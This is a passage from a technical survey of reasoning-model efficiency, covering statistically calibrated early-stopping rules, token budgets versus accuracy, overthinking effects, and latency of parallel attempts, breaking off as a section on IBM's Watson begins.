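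Running two models can also waste tokens. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, a system with a hand-picked threshold sent 77 percent of the puzzles to the slow model. Total token use rose by 35 percent, because both models generated answers to those puzzles.

### Stopping when confident and giving up when stuck

An operator can also use a single reasoning model and stop it early. To decide when, the system interrupts the reasoning at intervals, asks for a provisional answer, and measures the model's confidence in it. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) sets two thresholds for this confidence. The system returns the answer if confidence reaches the upper threshold and gives up on the question if confidence falls to the lower one.

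The lower threshold rises along an S-shaped curve as the model uses more tokens. A model with 20 percent confidence may continue at the start, but has to stop if it's still at 20 percent after using most of its budget. A constant lower threshold would miss such cases, because it would stop the model only if its confidence dropped.

The thresholds can fail in different ways, so each has its own measure of loss. For the upper threshold, the loss is 1 if the system stops with a wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. For the lower threshold, it is the share of provisional answers that would have been correct between the point where the system gives up and the end of the budget. If the system gives up at the fifth of ten checkpoints, and three of the six answers from the fifth checkpoint onward would have been correct, the loss is 0.5. The loss is therefore small if the model would have had the right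 answer at only a few of the remaining checkpoints.

Wang and colleagues tested this on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, using only 50 calibration questions and repeating the test over 40 random divisions of the problems. Thresholds chosen by the plain average often exceeded the risk target on new problems, particularly the lower thresholds, whose curve has several adjustable parameters. Thresholds corrected for the small sample stayed below the target.

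Giving up helps more when more of the questions are too hard. When three quarters of the questions were within the model's ability, the lower threshold saved little. When half or more were too hard, many runs would have used the whole budget without reaching the upper threshold, so the lower threshold saved many more tokens at similar accuracy. These comparisons counted every abstention as a wrong answer, so a user who prefers "I don't know" to a wrong answer would benefit more.

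The guarantee is weaker with both thresholds than with one. It assumes that the risk changes in only one direction as each threshold moves. Wang and colleagues also set the upper threshold first, without accounting for the lower one. If the lower threshold then stops more solvable questions than unsolvable ones, the error rate at the upper threshold could exceed its target. They consider this unlikely in practice.

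### A learned rule or the same budget for everyone

The simplest way to save tokens is to give every question the same budget. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, compared such fixed budgets with a rule that learns when to stop, under the same limit on lost-correct risk. This risk is the share of all questions that the model would answer correctly with full reasoning but gets wrong by stopping early.

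They give an example. The ages of Darrell and Allen are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and the question is how old Allen will be in ten years. Allen is now 99, so the correct answer is 109. A reasoning model worked on this for 1,060 tokens, and its provisional answers were:

| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

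The model's early answer, 99, was Allen's present age. The model would answer incorrectly with a budget of 256 tokens, but a budget of 512 would give the correct answer with about half the tokens. A rule that stopped as soon as two consecutive answers agreed would have returned 99 after 128 tokens.

Dong and colleagues' learned rule is a small statistical model that looks at eight features at up to 14 checkpoints, including the answering model's confidence, how often its provisional answer has changed, and how often words like "wait" appear in its reasoning. The rule estimates whether stopping now is safe, meaning that the provisional answer is right or the answering model would end up with a wrong answer anyway.

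Dong and colleagues used Learn-then-Test with the exact binomial test to find safe settings. They tested the budgets from longest to shortest and the learned rule's thresholds from most to least conservative. Of the settings that passed, they chose the one that used the least computation. They tested 15 combinations of four models and five sets of questions with a risk target of 5 percent, and averaged the results over 50 random splits into calibration and test questions.

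The learned rule saved 22.7 percent of the tokens on average, and the fixed budget 20.5 percent. The averages are close, but the results for single combinations differ widely:

| Questions | Model | Saved by fixed budget | Saved by learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 25.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 19.2% |
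| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 19.2% |
| GSM8K | R1-Llama-8B | 1.3% | 0.0% |

A fixed budget has to be long enough for questions the model solves late. On GPQA-Diamond, the Qwen3 models settled on the right answer only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens for one in ten of the questions they answered correctly. With a short budget, the models would miss too many of these questions, while the learned rule can stop reasoning earlier on others. In the last row, the model reasoned for only 153 tokens on average, so neither method had much to cut.

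On MMLU-Pro, the fixed budget did better because full reasoning fails on 18 to 41 percent of the questions, depending on the model. Stopping early can't lose a correct answer on these questions, so the fixed budget cuts off all the long ones at no risk. This accounts for about 12 to 20 percentage points of its savings. The operator saves money, but the user just gets a wrong answer sooner. Dong and colleagues didn't test rules that can give up, which could at least warn the user in such cases.

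Rules that rely on a single signal, such as the model's confidence, did worse. When Dong and colleagues certified four of these rules together, the rules saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. A model is sometimes confident in a wrong provisional answer, so such a rule can meet a 5 percent target only with a very cautious threshold.

Which method is better also depends on the risk target and on prices. As the target rose from 5 to 20 percent, the better method changed at least once in 8 of the 15 combinations. The learned rule sends the reasoning back to the model at every checkpoint, which costs nothing extra if the operator's own computer keeps it in memory. If a provider charges a quarter of the output price for the resent text, the learned rule with 14 checkpoints saves nothing on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, while the fixed budget still saves 23.6 percent.

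When Dong and colleagues ran one of the models on a server, the average response time fell in proportion to the number of tokens. A fixed budget sped up the slowest answers the most. On MMLU-Pro, nine in ten answers arrived within 48 seconds with the fixed budget, 63 seconds with the learned rule, and 139 seconds with full reasoning.

An operator can use the calibration set to choose between the methods. This saved 23.7 percent on average, slightly more than always using the learned rule. But testing two families of settings splits the permitted 5 percent chance of a mistake between them, leaving 2.5 percent for each. A setting that loses 5 percent of all questions has a 3.9 percent chance of losing at most one of 99 calibration questions, so a setting with one loss passes the test at 5 percent but fails it at 2.5 percent. On GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-32B, where there were 99 calibration questions,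 the savings fell from 19.2 percent with the learned rule alone to 7.6 percent with the choice between the two methods.

The choice of statistical test matters even more. When Dong and colleagues replaced the exact binomial test with Hoeffding's inequality, the learned rule's average savings dropped from 22.7 to 0.9 percent. Most of the calibration sets had fewer than 600 questions, which is too few for Hoeffding's inequality to confirm a 5 percent target even if there are no losses.

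### An average can hide a bad group

All of these guarantees concern the average over the whole population of questions. If a tenth of the questions are hard and the system loses 30 percent of those but none of the others, its average loss is 3 percent, but the loss is 30 percent for customers who ask only hard questions.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models*, found this pattern in PAC Reasoning. On ZebraLogic, the average loss was 6.0 percent, below the 8 percent target, but the loss on the largest puzzles was far above it. To fix this, they divided the questions into groups and calibrated a separate threshold for each. This brought every group below the target, but reduced the token savings from 28 to 11 percent. On GPQA, the savings rose from 9 to 14 percent, because separate thresholds also let the fast model answer more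 questions in groups where it does well.

Setting a separate threshold for each group requires more calibration questions. With the exact test and a 5 percent target, a group needs at least 59 questions without a loss, so ten groups need at least 590. The guarantee also applies to each group separately, not to all groups together. If each of ten groups independently had a 5 percent chance of exceeding its target, all ten would meet their targets only about 60 percent of the time.

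When nobody has labelled the groups, Huang and colleagues' method forms them from the uncertainty scores. This protects groups of questions on which the fast model is similarly unsure. It doesn't necessarily protect the groups an operator cares about, such as patients with a particular disease, because their questions may be spread across all the score groups.

A guarantee for every question would remove the problem, but also most of the speed gained by using the fast model. *A note on conditional PAC-efficient reasoning in large language model routing* (2025) considers systems that provide such a guarantee without any assumption about where the questions come from. On almost every question where the fast model's loss is above the tolerance, such a system may use the fast model with a probability of at most α, for example 5 percent. This leaves an operator almost no room to accept some wrong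 answers in return for speed, as an average guarantee allows.

### Compared with what?

Lost-correct risk and the losses in PAC Reasoning are both measured relative to the slower model or the full run. With full reasoning, Qwen3-8B answers about 61 percent of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly. A stopping rule that meets a 5 percent target could therefore be right on only about 56 percent of them and wrong on 44 percent. Advertising "at most 5 percent loss" would be accurate, but most readers would mistake it for a limit on the share of wrong answers.

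This standard is useful because it measures only the harm from stopping early, which the operator controls with the threshold, since a stopping rule can't add to the model's knowledge. For open-ended requests, the standard also lets the operator calibrate the system without a list of correct answers, because the slow model supplies the reference. But if the slow and fast models make the same mistake, the measured loss is zero.

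Conformal Thinking's upper threshold uses the true answer instead, so it counts every wrong answer that the system returns because it was confident. It doesn't count wrong answers to questions that reach the end of the budget without meeting either threshold. An operator would have to add those to learn how many wrong answers users receive in total.

### When the questions change

Dong and colleagues also calibrated their rules on one set of questions and used them on another with the same model. The fixed budget and the learned rule each exceeded the 5 percent loss target in 18 of the 44 possible moves, with worst losses of 50.8 and 45.0 percent respectively. When they moved the rules for Qwen3-8B from GSM8K to the harder MATH-500, the fixed budget lost 22.6 percent of the questions and the learned rule lost 21.6 percent.

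Both methods exceeded the target mainly after moves to questions that need longer reasoning. In the 22 moves of this kind, the fixed budget exceeded it 17 times and the learned rule 16 times. In the 22 moves in the opposite direction, the fixed budget exceeded it once and the learned rule twice. But the budgets were then larger than necessary and saved 6.7 percent of the tokens, while a suitable budget would have saved 24.3 percent.

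Other experiments had better results with smaller changes or more cautious thresholds. PAC Reasoning calibrated its system on MATH-500 and then replaced 10 to 30 percent of the test problems with harder ones from the AIME. The average loss stayed below the target because the fast model was less certain about the new problems, so the system sent more of them to the slow model. Conformal Thinking's corrected thresholds also stayed within their targets when Wang and colleagues switched between AIME and GPQA-Diamond. The correction leaves a wide margin when the calibration set is small, which may explain this result. The theorem still doesn't cover changed questions, and Dong and colleagues' tests of a larger set of changes suggest that operators shouldn't rely on the targets being met when the questions change.

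After Dong and colleagues recalibrated by repeating the tests on sample questions of the new kind, the average loss was below 5 percent in all 44 moves. Recalibrating takes at least 59 new questions with known answers, or 72 if the operator chooses between two kinds of rule. With only 25 or 50, no early stop can pass the tests, so the model has to finish its reasoning every time. With 200, the fixed budget saved 19.1 percent, against 23.8 percent with the full calibration sets.

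The operator first has to notice that the questions have changed, which is hard to tell from the answers users receive. A wrong answer caused by stopping early looks like any other answer, and nobody knows what the model would have said with more time. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend regular audits, in which the model also finishes its reasoning on a sample of current questions with known answers.

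*Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents an online version of PAC Reasoning. It starts without a calibration set and has the slow model answer every question. As evidence accumulates, it raises the threshold and gives more questions to the fast model. It still runs the slow model on a random share of those questions as an audit, because otherwise it could no longer measure the loss.

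The evidence takes the form of a betting account for each threshold, which starts with 1 unit. Take a simplified case with a risk target of 8 percent, where the slow model checks every question. Each question without a loss increases the account by 8 percent, and each lost question reduces it by 92 percent. If the true loss rate is exactly 8 percent, the expected change is zero, because

0.92 × 1.08 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 1.

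At any higher loss rate, the account shrinks on average. By Ville's inequality, an account that isn't expected to grow has at most a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 10 units. Once the account reaches 10, the system can treat the threshold as safe with 90 percent confidence, provided that all lower thresholds have passed too. Reaching 10 units takes 30 questions without a loss. A test with a fixed number of questions would need 28, but the operator would have to choose that number in advance. With the account, the guarantee still holds if the operator checks after every question.

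In a test with a target of 8 percent and a mixture of easy and hard questions, the slow model answered 19 percent of the questions, and the system saved 41 percent of the tokens. In another test, the questions became harder over time. The original PAC Reasoning, calibrated on the earlier, easier questions, exceeded its 5 percent target, while the online version stayed below it.

The online guarantee is weaker when the questions change over time than when they come from a constant source. Yu and colleagues prove this weaker guarantee for a stricter rule, which requires more evidence before raising a threshold. In practice they recommend the ordinary rule, because it saves more and also stayed within the target in their tests. Even the stricter rule limits only the average loss since the start, weighted by the size of the bets. If all bets are equal, a system with a 5 percent target could lose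 none of its first 900 questions and half of the next 100 without breaking the guarantee.

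## Experiments on accuracy under different computing budgets

How much computation an operator can save by stopping a model early depends on how quickly its accuracy grows with the budget. Researchers have measured this in several ways, and their curves don't all show the same thing. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating the budget as a single number. An operator can use 10,000 tokens on one long chain of reasoning, on ten short attempts followed by a vote, or on a search that extends many partial solutions and drops the weak ones. These methods fail in different ways, so a result for one doesn't apply to the others.

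### How experimenters vary the budget

One design lets the model finish reasoning, then cuts the recorded reasoning at set points and makes the model answer from what comes before each cut. Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, did this every 100 tokens, from 200 to 1,600, on mathematics and science questions. Because all the answers come from the same runs, easy questions can't drop out and distort the accuracy curve. The design measures what users would get if they interrupted a model without warning, but not what the model would have done if it had known its limit from the start, when it might have skipped a long check. A wrong answer may also be due to the forced ending rather than the reasoning before it.

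Experimenters can instead tell the model its budget in advance, but models follow such instructions loosely. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found only a modest correlation between the requested budget and the number of tokens the models used, so they plotted accuracy against the actual length. Training can make a model better at working within a budget, but an experiment that uses such training compares two different models, and its result may not hold for a larger model or another subject.

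In the third common design, the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60 percent of the time, independently on each attempt. The majority of three attempts is then right 65 percent of the time, and the majority of 25 about 85 percent. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of 25 is right about 15 percent of the time, so voting lowers accuracy. When a question has many possible answers, a correct answer with 40 percent of the votes still wins if the wrong votes are scattered. Voting experiments therefore show how much of a model's error is random, because voting can't remove a mistake that most attempts share.

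### Early results

In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues compared revising one answer with searching through several. The better method depended on the problem's difficulty, and choosing between them accordingly matched a simple best-of-several method with about a quarter of the computing. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, giving it more computing helped more than switching to a model 14 times as large, but the larger model did better on the hardest problems.

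In the s1 study, which followed in January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on just 1,000 worked examples and controlled the length of its reasoning with a method called budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, they inserted the marker that ends it. To lengthen it, they removed that marker and added the word "Wait", which often made the model check its work. The longer reasoning raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50 to 57 percent, a gain of two problems out of 30.

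Later work found limits to this method. According to *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), accuracy rises at first as the reasoning gets longer, but the model then becomes unstable, starts repeating itself and loses accuracy. Models lengthen their reasoning mostly by revising what they have already written.

### Training a model to expect interruptions

Developers usually train reasoning models by letting them finish and rewarding a correct final answer. A model trained like this has no reason to reach the answer early. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, changed the reward. Their method, AnytimeReasoner, works as follows:

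1. The model writes eight chains of reasoning for each training problem, up to 8,000 tokens each.
2. The training program cuts every chain at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. At each cut, the model gives four short answers, and their average accuracy is the score for that budget.
3. The reward is a weighted average of the four scores. With equal weights, a chain that leads to the right answer from 4,000 tokens onwards earns 0.75, and one that gets there only at 8,000 tokens earns 0.25. Ordinary training would give both a reward of 1.
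4. To judge whether a stretch of reasoning helped, the program compares the scores that follow it with an expected level. It estimates this level from the chain's own earlier scores and from the other chains for the same problem.
5. The program also trains the model separately to give the best possible answer from unfinished reasoning.

Qi and colleagues trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tested it on five sets of problems. The comparison method, GRPO, rewards only the final answer. The average accuracies in percent were:

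| Training | Average over 32 budgets up to 8,000 tokens | At 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 39.8 | 45.6 |
| GRPO | 43.0 | 50.7 |
| AnytimeReasoner, reasoning rewarded only at 8,000 tokens | 44.9 | 52.7 |
| AnytimeReasoner, equal weight for all four budgets | 46.0 | 52.5 |

The full method beat GRPO by 3.0 points on average and by 1.8 points at the full budget. Most of the average gain came from steps 4 and 5, which gave the version in the third row a gain of 1.9 points. Rewarding the reasoning at shorter budgets added another 1.1 points on average but lowered accuracy at the full budget by 0.2 points. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the method gained up to about 5 points averaged across budgets, while its advantage at the full budget varied during training.

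Qi and colleagues also prove that if a model always extracts the best answer from its reasoning so far, its average accuracy over the budgets can't exceed its accuracy at the full budget. Such a model could ignore any later text that would mislead it, but real models often can't, so their accuracy can fall as they reason for longer.

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve early answers without training. They had a model write 64 chains of reasoning per problem, cut them at the same lengths, and found pairs in which one piece led to a much better answer than the other. They put one such pair for each budget into the prompt as an example. This improved the early answers of all seven models they tested, averaged over trip planning, AIME problems and graduate-level science. Most of Grok-3's gain came from trip planning, where the share of requirements it met at the largest budget rose from 75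 to 90 percent. Its science score stayed at about 70 percent.

Zhang and colleagues summarize each curve in one number, the Anytime Index. It is the area under the curve of the best score reached so far, divided by the area for a method with the highest score at every budget. Because it uses the best score so far, the index never falls when a model's answers get worse. On the science questions with an ordinary prompt, Grok-3 and GPT-oss-120B had nearly the same index, 63.5 and 63.8. An operator who used the index to choose between them would miss that, at the largest budget, Grok-3 got 69.8 percent right and GPT-oss-120B only 44.3 percent, less than its own average of 51.5 percent over all the budgets.

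### Right, wrong or unfinished

A response that has reached its token limit may not contain an answer. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B, a small language model, had to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. Any such factor must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 16. The two smallest such primes are 17 and 97, and 17 does not divide 2019⁸ + 1. Dividing 2019, 2019², 2019⁴ and 2019⁸ by 97 leaves remainders of 79, 33, 22 and 96, so 97 divides 2019⁸ + 1 and is the answer.

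In one attempt, the model used this argument and gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens. In another, it started the same way but wrote a remainder of 13 instead of 33, so it rejected 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. In a third, it tried small primes one after another and was still working on 43 when it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, so we don't know what it would have answered with more time.

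Jiang and colleagues' method, CRATER (Competing Risks Analysis of Token Expenditure in Reasoning), borrows from medical statistics, where patients may die of different causes or still be alive when a study ends. Each response can finish right, finish wrong, or still be running at the limit. Let h₁(t) be the rate at which responses still running after t tokens finish with a right answer, and h₂(t) the rate at which they finish with a wrong one. The share still running after t tokens is

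S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [h₁(u) + h₂(u)] du),

and the share that has finished with a right answer is

F₁(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) h₁(u) du.

Suppose responses finish with right answers at a constant rate of 8 percent per 100 tokens and with wrong answers at a constant rate of 2 percent. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, about 51 percent of responses finish right, 13 percent finish wrong and 37 percent are unfinished. If a harder question halves the rate of right answers but leaves the rate of wrong answers unchanged, the shares become about 30, 15 and 55 percent.

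CRATER estimates the rates of right and wrong answers from the text of the question and the choice of model, before the model writes anything. Jiang and colleagues fitted it to ten responses from each of ten small and medium-sized models on 1,400 competition problems, and tested it on another 1,387. The models wrote out their steps, but their separate reasoning mode was off, so the results apply to worked solutions of a few hundred to a few thousand tokens. In CRATER's fit, difficulty mainly slows down right answers. An increase of one standard deviation in the feature that best separates the difficulty levels halves the rate of right answers but lowers the rate of wrong ones by only about 7 percent.

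The rate at which each of the ten models produced right answers rose early and then declined. Right answers kept arriving after the peak, only more slowly, so the peak isn't necessarily where an operator should stop. For some models, including Qwen3-8B, the rate of wrong answers eventually exceeded the rate of right ones, so a response that finishes late is more likely to be wrong than right.

### Why accuracy among finished answers misleads

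Many tests report the share of finished answers that are correct and leave out the unfinished ones. Five of the ten models did best on this measure in Jiang and colleagues' test:

| Model | Unfinished at 4,096 tokens | Right, among finished responses | Right, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 6.8% | 98.4% | 91.6% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 3.6% | 98.2% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.3% | 98.1% | 94.8% |
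| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.7% | 97.7% | 88.2% |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.3% | 97.6% | 97.3% |

Gemma4-31B answered the most questions correctly of all ten models, but it ranks only fifth in accuracy on finished responses. Qwen3.5-9B scores slightly higher than Gemma4-31B on that measure, although its accuracy across all questions is 9 percentage points lower. Qwen3.5-9B's unfinished responses were probably on harder questions, so leaving them out makes its test easier.

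Measuring accuracy only among finished responses can make a larger budget look worse. Suppose 40 of 100 responses finish within 500 tokens, and 39 of those are right. Within 4,000 tokens, 95 finish and 85 are right. Accuracy among finished responses drops from 97.5 to 89.5 percent, while the number of right answers more than doubles. Counting unfinished responses as wrong avoids this problem, but it no longer distinguishes missing answers from wrong ones. That difference matters to users because they can see when an answer is missing but not when it is wrong.

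### Choosing a model and a budget for each question

Jiang and colleagues then used CRATER to choose one of the ten models and one of eight token limits for each question. They assumed prices per token that rise with model size and accuracy, with Gemma4-31B costing about 11 times as much as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They compared CRATER with three alternatives. The first always uses Gemma4-31B with the full limit. The second picks at random from a fixed mixture of models, regardless of the question. The third finds the most similar questions in the training data and uses their results.

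| Method | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Mean cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Gemma4-31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | – |
| Fixed mixture | 96.4% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 20% |
| Similar questions | 96.4% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 44% |
| CRATER | 96.4% | 2.5% | 1.1% | 53% |

CRATER cut the mean cost by 53 percent but lost about 9 right answers per 1,000 questions. About 8 of those 9 became unfinished responses, and only 1 became a wrong answer. An operator could detect the unfinished responses and send those questions to the expensive model.

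The 53 percent saving depends on the assumed prices, and it was smaller when Jiang and colleagues removed the price differences due to model size. The fixed mixture saves 20 percent without using the question, so using the question accounts for the other 33 points. CRATER kept the full token limit for most questions, and nearly all of the saving came from using cheaper models, so the result provides little evidence about choosing token limits.

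### Longer attempts or more of them

The same data show where accuracy flattens. Averaged over the ten models, at least one attempt gave the right answer on this share of the questions:

| Token limit per attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 9.1% | 10.5% |
| 512 | 48.3% | 51.4% |
| 1,024 | 81.2% | 83.8% |
| 2,048 | 92.0% | 93.8% |
| 4,096 | 94.4% | 95.8% |

With five attempts per question, raising the limit on each attempt from 512 to 1,024 tokens increases the success rate by 33 percentage points, while raising it from 2,048 to 4,096 adds 2.4. Five attempts of up to 1,024 tokens have the same total token limit as ten of up to 512, but they succeed on 81 percent of the questions instead of 51 percent. The difference almost disappears at higher limits, where five attempts of up to 4,096 tokens succeed on 94.4 percent and ten of up to 2,048 on 93.8 percent. More attempts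 are therefore a poor substitute for longer ones when most attempts would be cut off before reaching an answer.

Extra attempts also help less than a simple calculation suggests. If every question had a 20 percent chance of success on each attempt, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once on 89 percent of the questions. But if the model always solves a fifth of the questions and never solves the rest, attempts after the first add nothing, and the share stays at 20 percent. Real questions fall between these two cases. When Jiang and colleagues applied the simple calculation to CRATER's predictions for ten attempts of 512 tokens, it gave 90 percent, far above the 51 percent they measured. After they adjusted the predictions for systematic errors and for the remaining differences between questions, the result was 52 percent.

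These figures count a question as solved if any attempt is right, but a system still has to pick that attempt. For the prime factor problem, the three attempts above gave 97, 353 and no answer, so a vote would end in a tie. Checking works better here, because a program can confirm by division that 353 isn't a factor.

Difficulty also changes the point at which further reasoning stops helping. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked how often answers to individual problems changed as models continued, and found that overthinking began at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and about 8,000 on hard ones. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models tend to write too much on simple problems and too little on complex ones. On trivial questions, reasoning models can write tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary language models while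 being only marginally more accurate.

### When more thinking lowers accuracy

*Thinking Past the Answer* distinguishes verbose overthinking, in which a model wastes tokens, from harmful overthinking, in which it abandons a correct answer it had already reached. A smaller budget saves money in both cases but improves accuracy only in the harmful one.

Gema and colleagues designed tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In the simplest one, the prompt contains the statement "you have an apple and an orange", then irrelevant statements about probabilities or pieces of program code, and finally the question of how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right without reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent when the distractions were mathematical and to about 80 percent when they were code. The models'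 written reasoning often included the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details.

OpenAI's o3 was less sensitive to these distractions, but it had trouble with questions that looked like famous puzzles. One variant mentions a room of people in which there is a 50.7 percent chance that two share a birthday, and then asks how many rooms there are. The wording resembles the birthday paradox, and models tried to apply its solution even though the answer was 1. Adding distractions made o3 more accurate here, probably because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

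Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours studied was the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation to actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. When Gema and colleagues included 8 or 16 examples of students with known grades in the prompt, this effect mostly disappeared.

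The researchers ran the tests in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked for different amounts of reasoning and compared the averages. In the natural version, they drew five responses to each question without mentioning a budget and ranked them by length. The most dramatic result came from the natural version, where DeepSeek R1's accuracy on questions with five mathematical distractions fell from 70 percent for the shortest responses to 30 percent for the longest. But a model may write more because it got confused early, so the length could be an effect of the error and not its cause. DeepSeek R1 showed no such drop in the controlled version. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the counting task fell in both versions, which is much better evidence that longer reasoning lowered accuracy.

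On logic puzzles, accuracy again declined consistently in the natural version, while the controlled results were mixed. Claude Opus 4 improved with moderate reasoning, then got worse and finally recovered. Gema and colleagues also found no decline on four standard sets of arithmetic problems. Long reasoning can therefore be harmful when the prompt contains irrelevant material that looks useful, but it isn't harmful in general.

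The 2026 survey reports that many other studies have found that accuracy rises with reasoning length, peaks and then declines. *Thinking Long, but Short* notes that one much-cited study, by Marjanović and colleagues, grouped sampled solutions by their length, which gives it the same weakness as the natural version. The strongest counter-evidence is Zhou, Rong and Lin's finding, described earlier, that most apparent declines in their tests vanished when they followed the same runs from one budget to the next. They tested mathematics without distractions, so their result doesn't contradict Claude Opus 4's decline on the counting task, but it weakens the case for a general peak beyond which more reasoning lowers accuracy.

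Training can also change how accuracy varies with the length of reasoning. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound recordings. Without special training, accuracy fell sharply as the reasoning got longer, and with standard training it fluctuated without clearly improving. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning steps and penalised overthinking, accuracy peaked at 77.1 percent with about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. At least some of the harm from long reasoning therefore comes from how developers train a model.

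### Easy questions and consistency

Models have improved a lot since the tests with Claude Opus 4 and o3, but they still make errors on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants.

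The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every repeated try and every variant in a family, they averaged 85.8 percent, with a range of 80.5 to 92.4 percent. Some drop is inevitable, since a model that succeeds on 97 percent of independent tries will get four in a row right only 88.5 percent of the time. But for the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points. These models can often solve the problem but don't do so reliably, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

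Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text and symbolic tasks. A likely reason is that the model reasons from what it has already extracted from the picture. If it has misread the colour of a letter, 1,000 more tokens of text will mostly build on that mistake, but a model that has miscounted the letters in a written word can spell the word out and count again. An operator who gives all questions a larger budget would therefore pay for more reasoning on pictures for little gain in accuracy.

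Kelly and colleagues used an original question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered it wrongly at least once in four tries. The error rates therefore don't apply to easy questions in general, and models would probably do better on a random selection.

### Tokens and seconds

All of these experiments set their budgets in tokens, but users' waiting time is measured in seconds, and models generate tokens at different speeds. In Jiang and colleagues' test, Gemma4-31B used 595 tokens on average and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B used 1,062. Gemma4-31B uses all of its 31 billion parameters for every token, while the Qwen model uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion. If the time per token is proportional to the number of active parameters, which is roughly true for a single request, the Qwen model finishes almost six times faster despite generating nearly twice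 as many tokens. A comparison at equal token budgets would therefore favour Gemma4-31B, the slower model.

Under a wall-clock deadline of 30 seconds, a model that writes 34 tokens per second can write about 1,020 tokens. If the server gets busy and the speed halves, it can write only 510. In the table of repeated attempts, this lowers the success rate with five attempts from 81 to 48 percent. At four times the original speed, the model could write about 4,080 tokens, and halving the speed would lower the success rate by only about 2 points. A token budget does not reveal this risk, because a slowdown delays the answer without changing the number of tokens.

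A test with a real deadline would have to keep the hardware and the number of other users constant, and count every late answer as a failure. BlinkDB let users set time limits in seconds for database queries. Dong and colleagues set their limits in tokens, but response times on their server fell proportionally, which suggests that curves of accuracy against tokens can be converted into curves of accuracy against time for one model on one machine. The conversion would fail if the load changed.

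Generating several answers at once takes much more computing but only slightly more time than generating one. To write one token, a processor has to read the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A model with 9 billion parameters, stored in 4 bits each, takes up 4.5 gigabytes. A processor that reads 900 gigabytes per second needs at least 5 milliseconds to read them all, so it can write at most 200 tokens per second for a single answer. If it writes ten answers at once, it reads the parameters once per step and uses them for all ten. It then produces almost 2,000 tokens per second in total, and each answer takes only slightly longer than it would alone.

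This has limits. The processor also has to read the stored text of each answer, which grows as the answers get longer. With enough answers, the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. A busy server already works on many users' requests at once, so extra attempts for one user slow down the others. If the provider charges per token, the cost also grows with the number of attempts.

A vote among parallel attempts takes as long as the slowest attempt. At 50 tokens per second, the three attempts at the prime factor problem would take 172 seconds one after the other and 82 seconds in parallel. A system that can check answers doesn't have to wait for all three and could return the answer 97 after 30 seconds. Shorter token limits also reduce the delay. Ten parallel attempts limited to 2,048 tokens each have about the same success rate as five limited to 4,096, and the same maximum total tokens, but the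 longest possible wait is half as long.

An operator could also hold the vote at the deadline and count only the attempts that have finished. In this example, a deadline of 40 seconds would give the right answer, because only the attempt that found 97 would have finished. A deadline of 70 seconds would produce a tie between 97 and 353.

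## How question-answering systems in service meet their time limits

### Watson

Early versions of IBM's Watson took two hours to answer a question. IBM wanted Watson to win *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show where contestants can press a buzzer once the host has finished reading the clue, which takes about three seconds on average. A wrong answer costs money, so Watson also had to decide within those seconds whether to answer.

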